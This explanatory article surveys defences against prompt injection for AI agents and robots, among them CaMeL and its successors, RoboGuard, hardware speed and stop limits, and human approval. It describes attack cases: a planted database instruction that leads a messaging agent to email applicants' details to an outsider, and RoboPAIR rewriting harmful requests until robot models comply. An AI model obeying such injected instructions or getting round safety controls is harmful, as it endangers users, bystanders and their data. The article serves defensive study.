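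CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that it cut completion on a benchmark of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. However, they ran CaMeL without any policies, so the complete system would probably reduce completion further.

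CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports averages of 165 and 105 seconds per task with two models, at least ten times as long as with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much text and generated 2.7 times as much on a typical task, which increases the cost. A two-minute wait is tolerable when an agent is booking a meeting room, but it is far too long when the agent has to stop a robot arm.

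A plan written in advance also has to allow for whatever the agent might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, and the average plan grew from 52 lines of code to 213. A robot in a busy room would face a similar problem. *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests defences on tasks that change as the agent works, found that every defence it ran on GPT-4o sharply reduced usefulness.

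### What researchers have built on CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents that each run CaMeL can still be unsafe together. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

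Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Each of five models faced 949 attacked tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

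**Rules about the whole plan.** CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about what must happen later. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. For the side door, the rules might be

always (unlock ⇒ a guard has already approved)

always (unlock ⇒ eventually lock)

CaMeLoT maps every path the model's planned program could take, then searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the model has to rewrite the plan. In a security-office test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This difference was expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. A rule that a door must "eventually" lock also sets no deadline, so a door that locks an hour after the delivery would pass.

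Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak without being labelled by CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the note never runs, so the note never receives a "secret" label even though it reveals that the balance is high. The team designed LLMbda, a programming language with a computer-checked proof that it prevents this kind of leak. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed 75 per cent of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.2. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file.

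Code can strictly enforce a rule that is wrong. Xu and colleagues compared their own design, CapLite, with CaMeL and three other defences in which the agent's model writes what the code enforces. Before reading any outside text, CapLite's model lists the changes it will make. Code then allows a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object exactly, so no model writes the permissions.

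| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 676 | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | A chart of planned tool calls | 435 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | Planned steps and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% |
| CapLite | A plan, but no permissions | 0 | 28.1% |

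Larger models did not write safer permissions. In one family of models, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time with the smallest model and 14.2 per cent with the largest, because the larger ones followed injected instructions more readily. A team should therefore ask who wrote a rule as well as what enforces it. CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of a message, so an attacker could still get a false message sent to the right person.

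### More limits are not always better

*DefenseComposer* (2026) tested combinations of defences. One pair, which restricted the available tools and marked untrusted text, let 0.4 per cent of attacks through, and the agent completed 31 of 40 ordinary tasks. A combination of four defences let no attacks through, but the agent completed only two of the 40 tasks.

Tightness alone doesn't explain such losses. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unnecessary access several defences leave open. Two that were almost equal on that measure differed by 37 percentage points in the ordinary tasks they cost. What hurts is refusing a step the task needs, because one refusal can ruin the whole task. If a defence wrongly refuses 5 per cent of necessary steps, independently, a ten-step task survives with probability

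0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Some limits deliberately make an agent less capable. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues whose designs give up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks in exchange for security. This trade-off suits an assistant with five duties but not a general helper.

### Limits built into machines

Some attacks on robots never pass through a plan that software could check. A false touch reading affects the controller directly, and an intruder on the robot's Wi-Fi can bypass the model. A robot therefore needs limits enforced close to its motors.

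Speed limits reduce the harm a moving part can do, because its kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, though it also slows the work. A cap on force similarly limits the harm a gripper or a closing door can do. Both limits have to be set where the agent can't change them, unlike the obstacle avoidance on Unitree's Go2, which the robot's voice assistant could switch off.

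An independent safety controller is a separate device with its own sensors that can stop the machine but takes no orders from the agent. It might stop an arm whenever someone comes closer than

d = (person's speed + arm's speed) × reaction time + braking distance

If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves at 0.5, the controller reacts in half a second and the arm needs 0.1 metres to brake, the required separation, d, is 1.15 metres. With a language model in the loop and a reaction time of two seconds, d would be 4.3 metres, and the arm could rarely work near people. Simple, fast electronics suit this job better. The controller also has to be independent of the robot in practice. If both receive software updates from the same service, one attacker could disable both.

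An emergency stop should work even when the software has failed, so it is usually a button wired directly to the motor's power or brakes. The Vision 60 robot's stop signal travelled over the network, so an intruder could block it. Some machines have to brake under control before losing power.

Attackers can also trigger stops, but making a stop harder to trigger would be dangerous in a real emergency. A sensible compromise is to let anyone nearby press the button, require a login for remote stops, and have a person check the machine before it restarts. Frequent false stops are a safety problem because staff may be tempted to bypass the stop mechanism.

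### Checking a robot's plan before it moves

Speed and force limits don't account for an action's context, so a robot that obeys them can still block a fire exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system designed to catch harmful plans of this sort.

RoboGuard starts from general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model uses these rules and the robot's current map of its surroundings to write precise restrictions, such as "never go to region 4" when a person is standing there. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to influence the restrictions. Ordinary software then compares the robot's plan with the restrictions and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

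The main tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour on simulated maps of a laboratory, an office building and an office park, with 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR is a program that rewrites a harmful request until the robot's model complies.

| Request | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
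| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted with full access to RoboGuard's workings | Not applicable | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The robot also completed all ten of its ordinary tasks with RoboGuard on. That is encouraging, but ten fairly simple tasks, such as finding objects, can't show that RoboGuard never interferes with ordinary tasks. The planner used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

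Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the restrictions, but they can't prove that the restrictions are correct, because a model writes them. When they stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the share of unsafe plans in the office building rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, although the proof still held. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, so an attacker who can hide a person from the robot's sensors can defeat it. PROTEA, the newer plan checker, also needs an accurate description of the room.

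An agent can also try an action in simulation first. Garby and colleagues' software agent practises on an artificial bank account until its program works, and only then uses the real one. A mistake during practice therefore can't pay a real bill twice. For a robot arm, a simulator can detect a collision with a shelf whose position has been modelled, but it won't account for someone who walks in afterwards or a box that is heavier than expected. If the simulator models the room using the robot's own sensors, a false reading will give the simulator and the robot the same wrong information.

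Simulated results can also look worse than real ones. RoboGuard did better on the real robot than in simulation, which Ravichandran and colleagues attribute to the harder scenes they could create in the simulator.

### When a person should approve

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where mistakes would be serious or hard to undo. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For the office building, the classification might look like this:

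| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a room's temperature | Nothing to undo | None |
| Set the heating between 17 and 23 degrees | Yes | Automatic, with a log |
| Email a new address outside the building | No | The manager confirms |
| Unlock the side door at night | The unlocking, but not a burglary | A guard confirms |
| Switch off the heating's frost protection | The setting, but not a burst pipe | The assistant has no access |

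The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents may be a weaker check than it sounds, because agents that run on the same model and read the same malicious email may all make the same mistake.

People get tired of approving an agent's actions. Willison warns that users who face constant requests may start saying yes to everything, and mentions a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through requests create only an illusion of oversight. Both warnings are reasonable, but neither source measures how often tired people approve a harmful action. The effect could be large. If the share of harmful requests that a person catches fell from 90 to 50 per cent, five times as many would get through.

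The number of confirmation requests therefore matters. In 8 to 12 per cent of CapLite's failures in Xu and colleagues' tests, it needed a confirmation that nobody gave. These cases made up roughly 6 to 9 per cent of all tasks, and a person could probably keep up with that many requests. The guard's screen should show the door and time from the actual command rather than the agent's summary, since a hijacked agent could write a reassuring one.

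A person cannot approve each action in fast physical work. The agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring but give no measured times. A robot arm that computes five movements a second makes 144,000 in an eight-hour shift. A person can instead approve the task, the work area and the top speed beforehand, and have the safety controller stop any movement outside those limits.
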